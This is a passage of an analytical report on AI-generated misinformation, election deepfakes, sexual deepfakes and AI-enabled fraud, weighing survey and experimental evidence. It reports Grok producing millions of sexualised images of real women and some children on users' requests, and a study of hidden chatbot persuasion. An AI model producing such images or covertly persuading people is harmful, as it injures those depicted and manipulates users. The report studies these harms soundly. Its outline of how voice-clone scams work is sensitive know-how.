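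The increase on French Facebook, from 16% to about 21%, is weak support for the argument because it probably comes from the calculation and not from a change on Facebook. The spring figure was already 21.3% after Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected it for the first fact-checker's likely mistakes.

Most of YouTube's overall rise seems to come from Slovakia. A ten-point increase there would add about 2.5 points to the four-country average, which rose by about four. Slovakia is outside Western Europe, so this part of the rise cannot explain why people in Spain or Germany became more concerned.

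The change in data access between the two waves also matters here. According to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025), researchers found TikTok and YouTube videos in spring by imitating ordinary searches. The spring collection contained about 15,000 TikTok videos with some 8.3 billion views, or more than 500,000 views each, while the October collection contained about 107,000 with 2.5 billion views, or about 23,000 each. The October collection therefore included many more of the less popular videos. Accounts that repeatedly post misinformation tend to have smaller followings than credible ones, so this change could have raised the measured share even if nothing on TikTok had changed. Weighting the sample by views reduces the problem but can't remove it.

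Perceived exposure can be compared over a longer period. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose in 22 EU countries and fell in four. In Sweden it rose by 14 points, and the share calling false information a major threat in Pew's surveys rose by ten points. In the Netherlands perceived exposure rose by 19 points, one of the two largest increases in the EU, but Pew found no significant change in worry. In Spain it rose by 13 points. Pew found no significant change in worry there either, but the Reuters Institute found a clear increase, so the answer for Spain again depends on which survey question one uses.

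In the Philippines, worry stayed level over the past year, at 67% in 2025 and 66% in 2026, even though trust in news fell. A worldwide surge in AI news would have reached Filipinos too, so the rise in worry in Western Europe probably had more local causes, or else concern in the Philippines was already near its maximum.

Changes over time give more support than the country rankings do to the idea that worry tracks exposure, but not much. Two trends that can each only go up or down will agree half the time by chance. Spain is the only country where measured misinformation and worry both rose, and the rise in measured misinformation coincided with a new method of collecting videos.

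### Fact-checkers, languages and averages

The comparison between countries also assumes that the four teams of fact-checkers, one per country, apply the same standard. Science Feedback estimated the labelling errors for each country separately. These estimates can reveal when a junior fact-checker disagrees with a senior colleague, but not when a whole team is stricter than the others, because both colleagues belong to the same team. To test for that, the teams could all label one common set of posts, for example in English.

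Differences in strictness between fact-checking teams are unlikely to explain the whole French result. To bring France's 17.5% down to Spain's 5%, a more lenient team would have to reject about seven in ten of the French misinformation labels. Two fact-checkers on the same team chose the same category 87.5% of the time in the spring, so such a large disagreement between professionals would be surprising. Differences in strictness could more easily change the order of Poland, Slovakia and Spain, where the gaps are only one to three percentage points.

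The search terms raise a similar problem. The researchers translated most of them identically into the four languages and adapted only the terms for national politics, but the same word can be an ordinary news term in one country and a slogan in another. X has no filter for Slovak, so they used the Czech one there and relied on fact-checkers to discard posts irrelevant to Slovaks. They kept a term only if it returned viral posts (more than 50,000 views or 1,000 interactions). The threshold was the same for France, with about 68 million people, and Slovakia, with about five million, so the Slovak list may lean towards the most popular subjects.

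Even perfect national figures would not show whether the people who worry are the ones who see more misinformation. Suppose 80% of people in one country are worried and 50% in another. In the first country, worried people see five misleading posts a week and the others see ten, an average of six. In the second, worried people see three and the others see five, an average of four. Worried people see fewer misleading posts in both countries, but a comparison of the national averages would suggest that seeing misinformation makes people worry, because the more worried country has the higher average exposure.

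This pattern is plausible. In the older studies, a small share of users made most of the visits to fake-news sites, and people who read such sites every day presumably trust them. In several European countries, supporters of right-wing populist parties are less worried than others about false information online. If some of them also see more of it, national averages would be a poor guide to who is worried and why. Researchers could settle this by asking people about their worries and, with their consent, recording what they see.

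## Effects on beliefs and elections

Even a complete record of what people saw would not show whether that content changed their beliefs or behavior. For a fake to affect an election, voters have to notice it, believe it, change their opinion because of it, and then vote differently. Fewer people reach each successive step.

### From seeing a fake to acting on it

Most voters never see any particular fake. Livernoche and colleagues found that deepfake posts around the 2025 Canadian election drew fewer views than other posts in every political camp. Many people who do see a fake recognise it, are unsure about it, or reject it because it clashes with their politics. Only 9.4% of the comments Mohamed sampled on the AI-made recording of Sudan's army commander expressed trust in the post.

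People who believe a fake about a politician often disliked that politician already, so the fake can't lower their opinion much. Others think less of the candidate but still vote for them out of party loyalty. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the 16% who believe the fake, which comes from an experiment described below.

| Step | Share who take it | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
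| All voters | | 5,000,000 |
| Notice the fake | 10% | 500,000 |
| Believe it | 16% | 80,000 |
| Think worse of the candidate than before | 25% | 20,000 |
| Vote differently | 10% | 2,000 |

If all 2,000 switch to the main opponent, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. A change that small would almost never decide an election, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A fake that convinced twice as many viewers would change twice as many votes, which is still a tiny number.

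A deepfake can influence some people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfaked confession and warned them it was fake. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

### What experiments find

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions of a video in which a deepfaked Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. One was the full video, which reveals the trick at the end, and the other two were short clips without the ending. About 16% of participants thought Obama had really said the words, 51% thought he had not and 33% did not know. The short clips did not deceive significantly more people than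 the full video, but they left more people unsure (35–37%, compared with about 28%).

In *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether video deceives people more than other formats. They invented scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren and presented them to Americans as deepfake videos, audio clips or text. Nearly half the viewers believed the deepfakes, but audio and text deceived people about as often. The rate was higher than in the British experiment, probably because the scandals were more plausible than Obama swearing on camera. Both experiments used clips made with much weaker tools than those available in 2026, so they may understate how convincing current deepfakes are.

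Believing a fake can also change opinions. Dobber and colleagues (2020) showed 278 Dutch participants either a real video of a Christian Democrat politician or a deepfake in which he joked about the crucifixion. Those who saw the deepfake liked the politician less, but on average they didn't like his party any less. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites this result and warns that campaigns could strengthen such effects by sending different deepfakes to different groups.

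Few persuasion experiments have used the same design in several countries. One that did, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), tested chatbots rather than deepfakes. Voters talked to a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate. On a 100-point scale, it moved opposing voters toward that candidate by about four points in the United States and about ten in Canada and Poland. If the effects of deepfakes vary as much between countries, American experiments are a poor guide to their effects elsewhere.

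Participants in these experiments had to look at the material. The largest attempt to remove that requirement also involved chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

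Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote and estimated that the hidden persuasion would shift 1% of voters and the open conversation 21%.

Part of this difference arose because 40% of the hidden persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation that mentioned it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the service to bring it up more often. If the instruction had no effect on people who never encountered the subject, its effect on the others was about 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or 0.057 standard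 deviations. That is only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so missing the message explains little of the gap. The main reason is probably that a passing remark persuades people less than a whole conversation on the subject.

The open conversation may also have looked more effective because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but three weeks later the effect had fallen by about 40%, to 0.101.

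A deepfake in someone's feed competes with everything else on the screen, so it is more like a passing remark from a chatbot than an open conversation with one. Experiments that make people watch a deepfake and question them straight afterwards therefore probably overstate its effect in ordinary use. However, this inference relies on evidence about chatbots, and a shocking video may be more memorable than a chatbot's comment about basic income.

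### How small an effect can a study detect?

An effect that would decide a close election can be too small for most experiments to detect. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people each, about half of whom support a candidate. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.5 ÷ n). An effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

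| People in each group | Smallest shift the study would usually detect |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points |
| 39,200 | 1.0 point |

Vaccari and Chadwick showed each version of the video to about 670 people. Calculated by the same method, the smallest difference in deception their study would usually have detected is about six percentage points. The short clips could therefore have deceived several more people in every hundred than the full video without the study showing it.

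Velez and colleagues report a standard error of 1.36 points for the hypothetical vote on basic income, so they would usually have detected a shift of about 3.8 points. Their confidence interval for the effect of the hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. It includes zero and shifts large enough to decide many elections, but nothing close to the 21 points from the open conversation. Their combined index of three questions is more precise, and with it they would usually have detected a shift of 0.05 standard deviations.

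When a study finds no effect, any effect was probably smaller than the study could detect. The stronger claim that there is no effect requires a narrow confidence interval around zero. This distinction matters even more for real elections, where researchers usually can't randomly assign who sees a fake.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Reviews of the 2024 elections found little sign that AI fakes had changed results. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half the cases had no deceptive intent, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US presidential result. They attributed this mainly to a lack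 of data on how such content affects voters.

Individual cases are just as hard to judge. In Ireland's 2025 presidential campaign, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, but she won. Audio deepfakes circulated before Slovakia's last parliamentary election and might have moved voters towards the party Smer, according to *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for losing, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), but a losing candidate's own account is weaker evidence still. The same paper cites research suggesting that deepfakes damage trust in elections and the media more than they damage any one candidate.

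#### Hungary, April 2026

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used AI fakes more than any party in the EU had before, according to Krekó and colleagues. Its best-known video showed a girl waiting for her father, a soldier who is captured and executed. The video drew 714,000 views on one Fidesz Facebook page and 842,000 on another. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that posted hundreds of AI videos supporting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, as Lee and Roache (2026) reported in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán*.

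Fidesz lost heavily, with 36.3% of the domestic list vote to the opposition party TISZA's 55.8%, according to *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* by Political Capital, a Budapest think tank. Political Capital concludes that the AI videos strengthened the views of existing Fidesz supporters but won over few others. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war, the campaign's main theme, fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

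The think tank also surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone in March 2026. Among social media users, 73% had seen manipulative AI content about politics. Among those who had encountered deepfakes, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had at some point believed a fake. Uncertainty was more common than deception, as in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment. The 37% is probably too low, because people who never discovered they had been fooled could not report it.

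None of this shows that the videos had no effect. Fear of war might have fallen further without them, and Fidesz might have lost by more. Much else also changed between the elections:

- Orbán faced a credible challenger, Péter Magyar, whose campaign concentrated on corruption, living standards and public services.
- Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers linked to Fidesz had paid for 87% of political advertising on the two companies' platforms in Hungary.
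- Journalists and experts warned voters about smear campaigns and Russian influence before they appeared. Political Capital includes itself among those who did this, so it has an interest in concluding that the warnings worked.

The gap between the parties was almost 20 points, so an effect of one or two points in either direction would be invisible in the result. *Orbán's Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick*, written by fact-checkers for Tech Policy Press, warns against judging the power of disinformation by an election result, whoever wins.

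*The Endgame for Hungary* (European Digital Media Observatory, 2026) reports that small Facebook pages aimed AI videos about the war at voters in the district of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Researchers may be able to estimate the videos' effect by comparing the change in the Fidesz vote there with the change in similar districts that the pages did not target. The estimate would be rough because it would rely on a single district, but it would isolate that effect better than the national result does.

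In 2025, Hungarians were more likely than people in any other EU country to say they often saw disinformation. If they were right, the country with the most exposure was also one where the government lost power despite running a huge campaign of fakes.

#### The US midterms, November 2026

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Spending in 2024 must therefore have been below about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the advertisements. Many did not disclose their use of AI (Franz and Ridout 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*).

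The Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

The defeat of the party that used AI most does not show that its advertisements failed. Campaigns tend to spend most in close or difficult races, so heavy use of AI and poor results could go together even if each advertisement helped a little. Still, the default assumption should be that the advertisements had little effect, because ordinary campaigning rarely changes votes in US general elections. Kalla and Broockman concluded this in 2017 from 49 field experiments, and a fake that works like an ordinary advertisement would probably do no better.

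Effects could still grow. Javaid (2026) writes in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies collected during the campaign will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. Researchers could measure the effect of an AI advertisement by having a campaign show it in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

### The 112 British cases

Studies of votes miss the cases in which a fake leads to violence, illness or financial loss. For *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Full Fact and the University of Westminster looked for such cases in 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. They searched Full Fact's website for mentions of AI and added some checks that did not mention it but that Full Fact's internal records marked as possibly AI-related.

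In the analysis, 94 of the 112 claims were judged substantively false or misleading, and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. The analysis used a harm-risk model, a series of questions that ends when an answer rules out a specific harm. Under this model, a false belief or a moment of fear does not count as harm by itself.

| What the model asks, in order | Claims ruled out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
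| Is the claim more than narrowly inaccurate? | 17 | AI image of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in US custody, where he really was |
| Would it matter if people acted on it? | 19 | Expensive car left untouched by the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | Cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters called fake |
| Can the believers cause harm, and might they want to? | 6 | Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire, which people in Dubai could see was false |

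These 66 claims had little or no potential for specific harm, and the other 46 passed every question. (The model ruled out only 17 of the 18 narrowly inaccurate claims on that ground, so one must have been classified differently at the next stage.) The 46 include a deepfake of a health expert selling menopause supplements and an AI image Elon Musk shared of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital.

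A claim that meets the model's criteria could cause harm, but nobody has shown that it did. One image appeared to show a survivor of the Bondi Beach shooting having fake blood applied. It drew antisemitic abuse and threats, but the researchers found no evidence of lasting damage to the man's health. The model also requires earlier research showing that similar claims have caused similar harm, so it could miss a new kind of harm.

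The 46 is also a poor guide to how often AI fakes are dangerous. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem to matter, which probably raises the share with potential for harm. But the sample contained no sexual deepfakes and only one claim classed as a scam, so it largely leaves out two of the best-documented harms. The model also depends on judgement, especially about how many people believed a claim. Full Fact inferred this partly from comments, which may not represent viewers who didn't comment.

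The role of AI was often uncertain as well. The fact checks established AI's involvement beyond doubt in only 33 of the 112 cases and called it almost certain in 13 more. These 46 cases are not the same 46 that could cause harm. The other checks were less certain or did not assess the role of AI directly. For example, some audio of the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, could have come from a human impersonator.

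### Why views did not predict harm

Of the 112 claims, 22 had at least a million views. More than half of these had little or no potential for harm, so at most ten (45%) passed the model's questions. At least 36 (40%) of the other 90 must then have passed. Widely viewed claims were therefore not much more likely than the others to have potential for harm.

View counts matter most when a harm requires many people to act. A false claim about a company usually has to persuade tens of thousands of customers before a boycott hurts the company. In other cases, one reader is enough. Few South Africans knew of a biologist's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki did, and he changed the country's health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

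AI fakes can reach powerful people in the same way. One fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, a rival party. It had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up on 3 December 2025 at Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which MPs question the prime minister. Full Fact had published its check six weeks earlier, so the video got Parliament's attention but did not fool it. A fabricated video of a coup in France was more successful that month, prompting an African leader to contact President Emmanuel Macron.

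### Slow effects and effects in war

Researchers who expect larger harms argue that most experiments miss the effect of repetition. People tend to find a claim more believable after they have encountered it several times, and an experiment with one clip cannot capture that. In the British sample, 30 claims were about the government either announcing new charges and fines or restricting personal freedoms. The fake announcements by Starmer often followed almost the same script. Someone who saw ten of them might come to distrust the government without remembering any single one.

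The best evidence for slow effects comes from ordinary media. After the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989, many people in Merseyside, in north-west England, boycotted *The Sun*, which had blamed Liverpool fans. Foos and Bischof found that the boycott made people there less hostile to the EU, which the paper had criticised for years. The evidence from Hungary is weaker. Political Capital attributes Hungarians' unusually low sympathy for Ukraine partly to years of government messages. Those messages helped Orbán win in 2022, before AI videos were common, but he lost in 2026 despite them.

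Neither example shows that occasional fakes have the same cumulative effect as a daily newspaper or a government's whole media network. Velez and colleagues found no sign over seven weekly surveys that hidden persuasion grew stronger with time. But this was a weak test of repetition, because the subject came up in only two or three conversations per participant on average. A proper test would follow the same people for years and record what they saw. Without one, the argument for slow effects is plausible but hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute any null result to the study being too short.

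The argument about war and unrest is different because it concerns quick action by a few people. False rumours contributed to mob killings in India in 2018, and false claims about the attacker helped set off riots in the UK in 2024 after the killing of three girls in Southport. AI was not necessary in either case. The Full Fact analysis describes tension building over years until a piece of news, true or false, triggers violence. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to start a riot, so experiments will always leave out the most serious cases.

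If a million people see a fake report of an attack, 9.4% believe it (the share of commenters who trusted the Sudanese recording), and one believer in a thousand acts on it, then 94 people act. That few people would almost never change an election, but they could burn down a building. Whether they turn violent depends more on local tension than on the number of fakes circulating, so a country's average exposure would poorly predict this kind of harm.

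## Sexual deepfakes and fraud

A false story must convince at least a small crowd to start a riot, but some fakes do harm when only one person sees them. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose former boyfriend sent her new husband intimate videos that the former couple had once made for fun with an app. She was terrified that the marriage would end. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

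Neither case would show up in the SIMODS prevalence figures, which cover only public posts about public affairs. If 10,000 people a year in some country became the subject of a sexual deepfake, and 200 people saw each one, the fakes would draw two million views in total, about as many as three clips like the AI-made video of Haifa. Researchers have to count victims rather than views to learn how much harm such fakes do.

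### Adults who report being victims

Image-based sexual abuse means taking, making or sharing intimate images of people without their consent, or threatening to share them. According to *Traces of Abuse* (2026), Umbach and colleagues found that 22.6% of about 16,000 people surveyed had experienced it. YouGov ran the survey online in ten countries in May and June 2023. The survey also asked about deepfake pornography, described to respondents as swapping someone's face onto a pornographic actor's, and 2.2% of adults across all ten countries said they had been victims of this since turning 18.

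The 2.2% covers several experiences. Among respondents, 1.2% said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to post or send one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2.2% as the share of people who had such images made of them, but the correct figure is 1.2%.

| Country | Report being a victim (95% interval) | Report making, sharing or threatening to share one |
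| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 3.7% (2.8–4.7%) | 2.4% |
| South Korea | 3.1% (2.3–4.0%) | 1.2% |
| Mexico | 2.9% (2.2–3.8%) | 1.2% |
| United States | 2.3% (1.6–3.1%) | 2.6% |
| France | 1.6% (1.1–2.3%) | 1.1% |
| Spain | 1.4% (0.9–2.1%) | 0.8% |
| Denmark | 1.0% (0.6–1.6%) | 0.7% |
| Netherlands | 1.0% (0.6–1.6%) | 0.4% |
| Poland | 0.9% (0.5–1.4%) | 0.5% |
| Belgium | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) | 0.3% |

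Each national sample had between 1,600 and 1,800 people, so a rate of 3% represents about 50 people. The intervals separate Australia, South Korea and Mexico from the bottom four countries, but the order within each group is uncertain.

Viewing deepfake pornography was more common than making it. About 6.2% of respondents had viewed the kind showing a celebrity, ranging from 2.8% in Poland to 8.0% in Australia, and 2.9% had viewed the kind showing an ordinary person. Men were 3.5 times as likely as women to have viewed the celebrity kind. These figures are probably too low, because YouGov asked only the 28% who knew at least a little about deepfake pornography.

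Men were also more likely than women to report that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them (1.6% versus 0.7%). In contrast, the sexual deepfakes that researchers find online mostly show women. Many of those women are actors and musicians, who are unlikely to be in an online panel. Criminals who blackmail men with fake videos may never publish them, so researchers who search websites would not find them.

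The survey must have missed some victims. YouGov asked people who had experience of digitally altered intimate images whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. The 2.2% therefore leaves out victims of nude still images made from ordinary photos, which are now among the easiest fakes to make. It also leaves out people who weren't sure what they had seen and victims who never found out.

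Careless answers push the figure the other way, because when almost everyone's true answer is no, a few mistaken yeses can raise it a lot. If 1% of non-victims said yes by mistake, a true rate of 1.2% would come out as 2.2%. But only 0.7% of Belgian respondents said yes, so if respondents are equally careless everywhere, mistakes explain at most 0.7 points of Australia's 3.7%.

These rates do not track worry about false information. Denmark and the Netherlands have the same rate, but the Dutch were clearly more worried about AI fakes in the Eurobarometer. Spain, the EU country most worried about disinformation, has a rate of only 1.4%. Australia has a slightly higher rate than South Korea, yet in Pew's 2024 survey Australians were only about half as likely as South Koreans to call made-up news a very big problem.

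### Children

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The figure comes from Disrupting Harm, a research project that UNICEF runs with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of organisations that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children. Researchers interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives results for nine of the countries. The other two, according to SpaceDaily, were Morocco and Tunisia.

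| Country | Children who say someone made AI sexual images of them in the past year | Estimated number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,300 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,000 |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 502,000 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 96,000 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 180,000 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,000 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,300 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 200 |

The large national estimates are based on small numbers of affected children. In Pakistan, 1.2% of a sample of 1,000 is 12 children, each representing about 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.1%, or 160,000 to 490,000 children. The combined estimate for the nine countries is more precise, but nearly half of it comes from Brazil.

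UNICEF Innocenti warns against using the project's results to rank countries. A high rate may mean that children are less safe, or that they recognise abuse and feel able to mention it, and a low rate may mean that they are ashamed. To reduce this problem, interviewers had children enter answers to personal questions directly on a tablet. In *Disrupting Harm in Mexico* (2026), ECPAT International still expects considerable under-reporting. Only 27% of the Mexican households approached took part, largely because interviewers couldn't establish whether many of the others had an eligible child.

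The same project asked children whether they worried that someone could use AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them, and in some countries up to two thirds did. Even in the worst-affected countries, only about one child in 25 had knowingly experienced it. That gap alone does not make the worry excessive, because people can reasonably fear something that has never happened to them, and these children may know a classmate who was a victim. Both worry and the rates of reported experience vary widely between countries, but UNICEF's statement does not give worry country by country, so we cannot tell from it whether the two vary together.

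### The Grok episode

At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and it would post the altered picture in the same thread. Abusers had previously needed an app, a copy of the photo, time to make the fake in private and somewhere to publish it, but with Grok they needed only to post one public message.

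Researchers measured the result in different ways.

| Who counted | When | What they examined | Share counted | What they counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January 2026 | More than 20,000 images | 53% | People in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million images, through a sample of 525,000 | 41% | Sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | About 11 days from 29 December | 4.6 million images, through a sample of 20,000 | 65% | Sexualised women, men and children |
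| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | About 50,000 conversations | 3% | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out |

The January figures are closer than they seem. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Women in minimal clothing therefore made up about 43% of all images, close to the New York Times estimate of 41% in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, got a higher share mainly because it included men and children, and it counted ordinary swimwear as sexualised.

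The total was therefore probably between 1.8 and 3 million images. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January and banned requests for real people in revealing clothing the week after. The 3% figure dates from after those restrictions. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined those in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as suspicious, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526. Part of the drop from January must come from differences in definition, because Fontana and colleagues counted only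 cases where a user clearly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person. The drop is too large for those differences to explain all of it. The researchers also could not open about 1,400 conversations whose images had disappeared, and X may have removed some of those images for being abusive.

In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, but excluding those lowers the share only from 3.05% to 2.94%. Nobody could verify these claims or the lack of consent in the other cases. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Fontana and colleagues estimated that 23% were private individuals, but this is a rough guess because their model identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

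The 1,526 confirmed cases were about one in 1,300 of all the Grok conversations collected. That prevalence is very low, but most of the cases targeted a particular person. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. Very few people can cause harm on this scale, and it can stop or start when one company changes a setting, even if public beliefs about fakes don't change.

None of these counts measures how many people Grok users targeted, because one man can request 20 versions of the same victim's photo. To link the images to surveys like UNICEF's, researchers would have to identify the people pictured, which would further invade their privacy.

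### When everyone knows it is fake

Sultana and colleagues interviewed a 23-year-old student in Bangladesh, whom they call Riya. Other students put her face on sexual images and shared them. She was pressured to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to abandon her studies. Other women in the study said people treat a woman in such an image as guilty, even when they know it is fabricated. One said a man in the same position would be forgiven.

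Sexual deepfakes can harm these women even when viewers know the material is fake. A woman can still lose her place at university, whereas a political deepfake fails if viewers recognise it. People's ability to spot fakes, which researchers have tested in many experiments, therefore has little bearing on this harm.

The study has 15 participants, all with some internet access, so it can't show how common such reactions are in Bangladesh, but it does show why the same image could do more damage in one country than in another. Research on Mexico suggests that the fact that an image is fake sometimes helps victims a little. Arora et al. argue that because the victim never took or shared an intimate photo, people find it harder to accuse her of recklessness, which can reduce self-blame and make her more willing to report. In Bangladesh, by contrast, women expected the police to ask why they had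 put photos online at all.

A count of victims therefore needs a second figure for how badly each was hurt. Children in the Disrupting Harm surveys who had experienced online sexual abuse were four times as likely as other children to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This gives only a rough idea of severity, because the calculation did not include AI-made images and the surveys cannot show whether the abuse came first.

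### Why official records miss most victims

Riya did not go to the police because she doubted that they could find the culprits and feared that a complaint would bring media attention. Children also rarely report online sexual abuse. UNICEF Innocenti found that fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline, and that children told nobody about more than 40% of them. Children most often stayed silent because they did not know where to go or whom to tell.

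Surveys and police records also miss victims who don't know that a fake exists. A young woman in Montenegro learned about hers during a school break, when an anonymous Instagram account sent it to her. If the sender had shown it only to friends, she might never have found out.

Reports to the UK's Report Remove service, which under-18s can use to have sexual images of themselves taken down, seem to cover only a small share of child victims of sexual deepfakes. Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports in 2025 that involved images the child believed were faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026. If British children had the average rate of UNICEF's nine countries, about 2%, there would be nearly 100,000 victims a year, and the 397 reports would represent about 0.4% of them. The real British rate may be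 quite different, but even at a tenth of that rate, the hotline's figures would leave out most victims.

Reports may be arriving twice as fast because there are more fakes or because more children know about the service. The service has let children mark an image as faked only since 2025, so some early users may have missed the option. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts confirmed illegal material in 268 of the 2026 reports, already more than the 221 for all of 2025. That makes a real increase more likely, but it doesn't rule out greater awareness of the service as the explanation.

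The News' *DRF report warns of spike in minors' cases, AI risks* (2026) describes the same trend in Pakistan, where the Digital Rights Foundation's helpline is receiving more reports of cases involving minors, some as young as six, and AI is playing a growing part. A country without such a helpline would have no comparable data, even if it had just as many victims.

### How AI-enabled fraud works

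In a voice-cloning scam, the victim answers the phone and hears what sounds like a relative in tears, saying there has been an accident or an arrest. Another person then takes the phone, claims to be a lawyer or police officer, asks for money immediately and tells the victim not to talk to anyone. The cloned voice may speak for only a few seconds. After that, the scam relies mostly on the victim's fear and haste, and the criminal needs no further technology. The victim therefore judges the voice under more pressure than volunteers in detection experiments, who can compare recordings calmly.

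Fake endorsements work more slowly. A deepfake of a well-known businessman or television presenter recommends an investment, and the victim fills in a form. A salesperson then phones them, often for weeks, and shows them an account in which their money seems to grow. Some victims can withdraw a little at first, which persuades them to put in more. Viewers also lose money, though less of it, when they buy useless pills promoted by AI-made doctors on TikTok.

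In the Arup case, fraudsters used the method on a company. The employee was at first suspicious of the message asking for a secret transfer, but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces on the call.

Police seldom learn whether a fraud involved AI. A victim who believed the voice cannot tell whether it was a clone or a good impression, and an ordinary phone call leaves no recording to examine. Police and banks usually sort cases by the story the criminal told, such as investment or impersonation, or by how the victim paid, rather than by the tool the criminal used. Some victims could also wrongly report a voice clone, because being fooled by one is less embarrassing than being fooled by a human impersonator.

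### What the losses show

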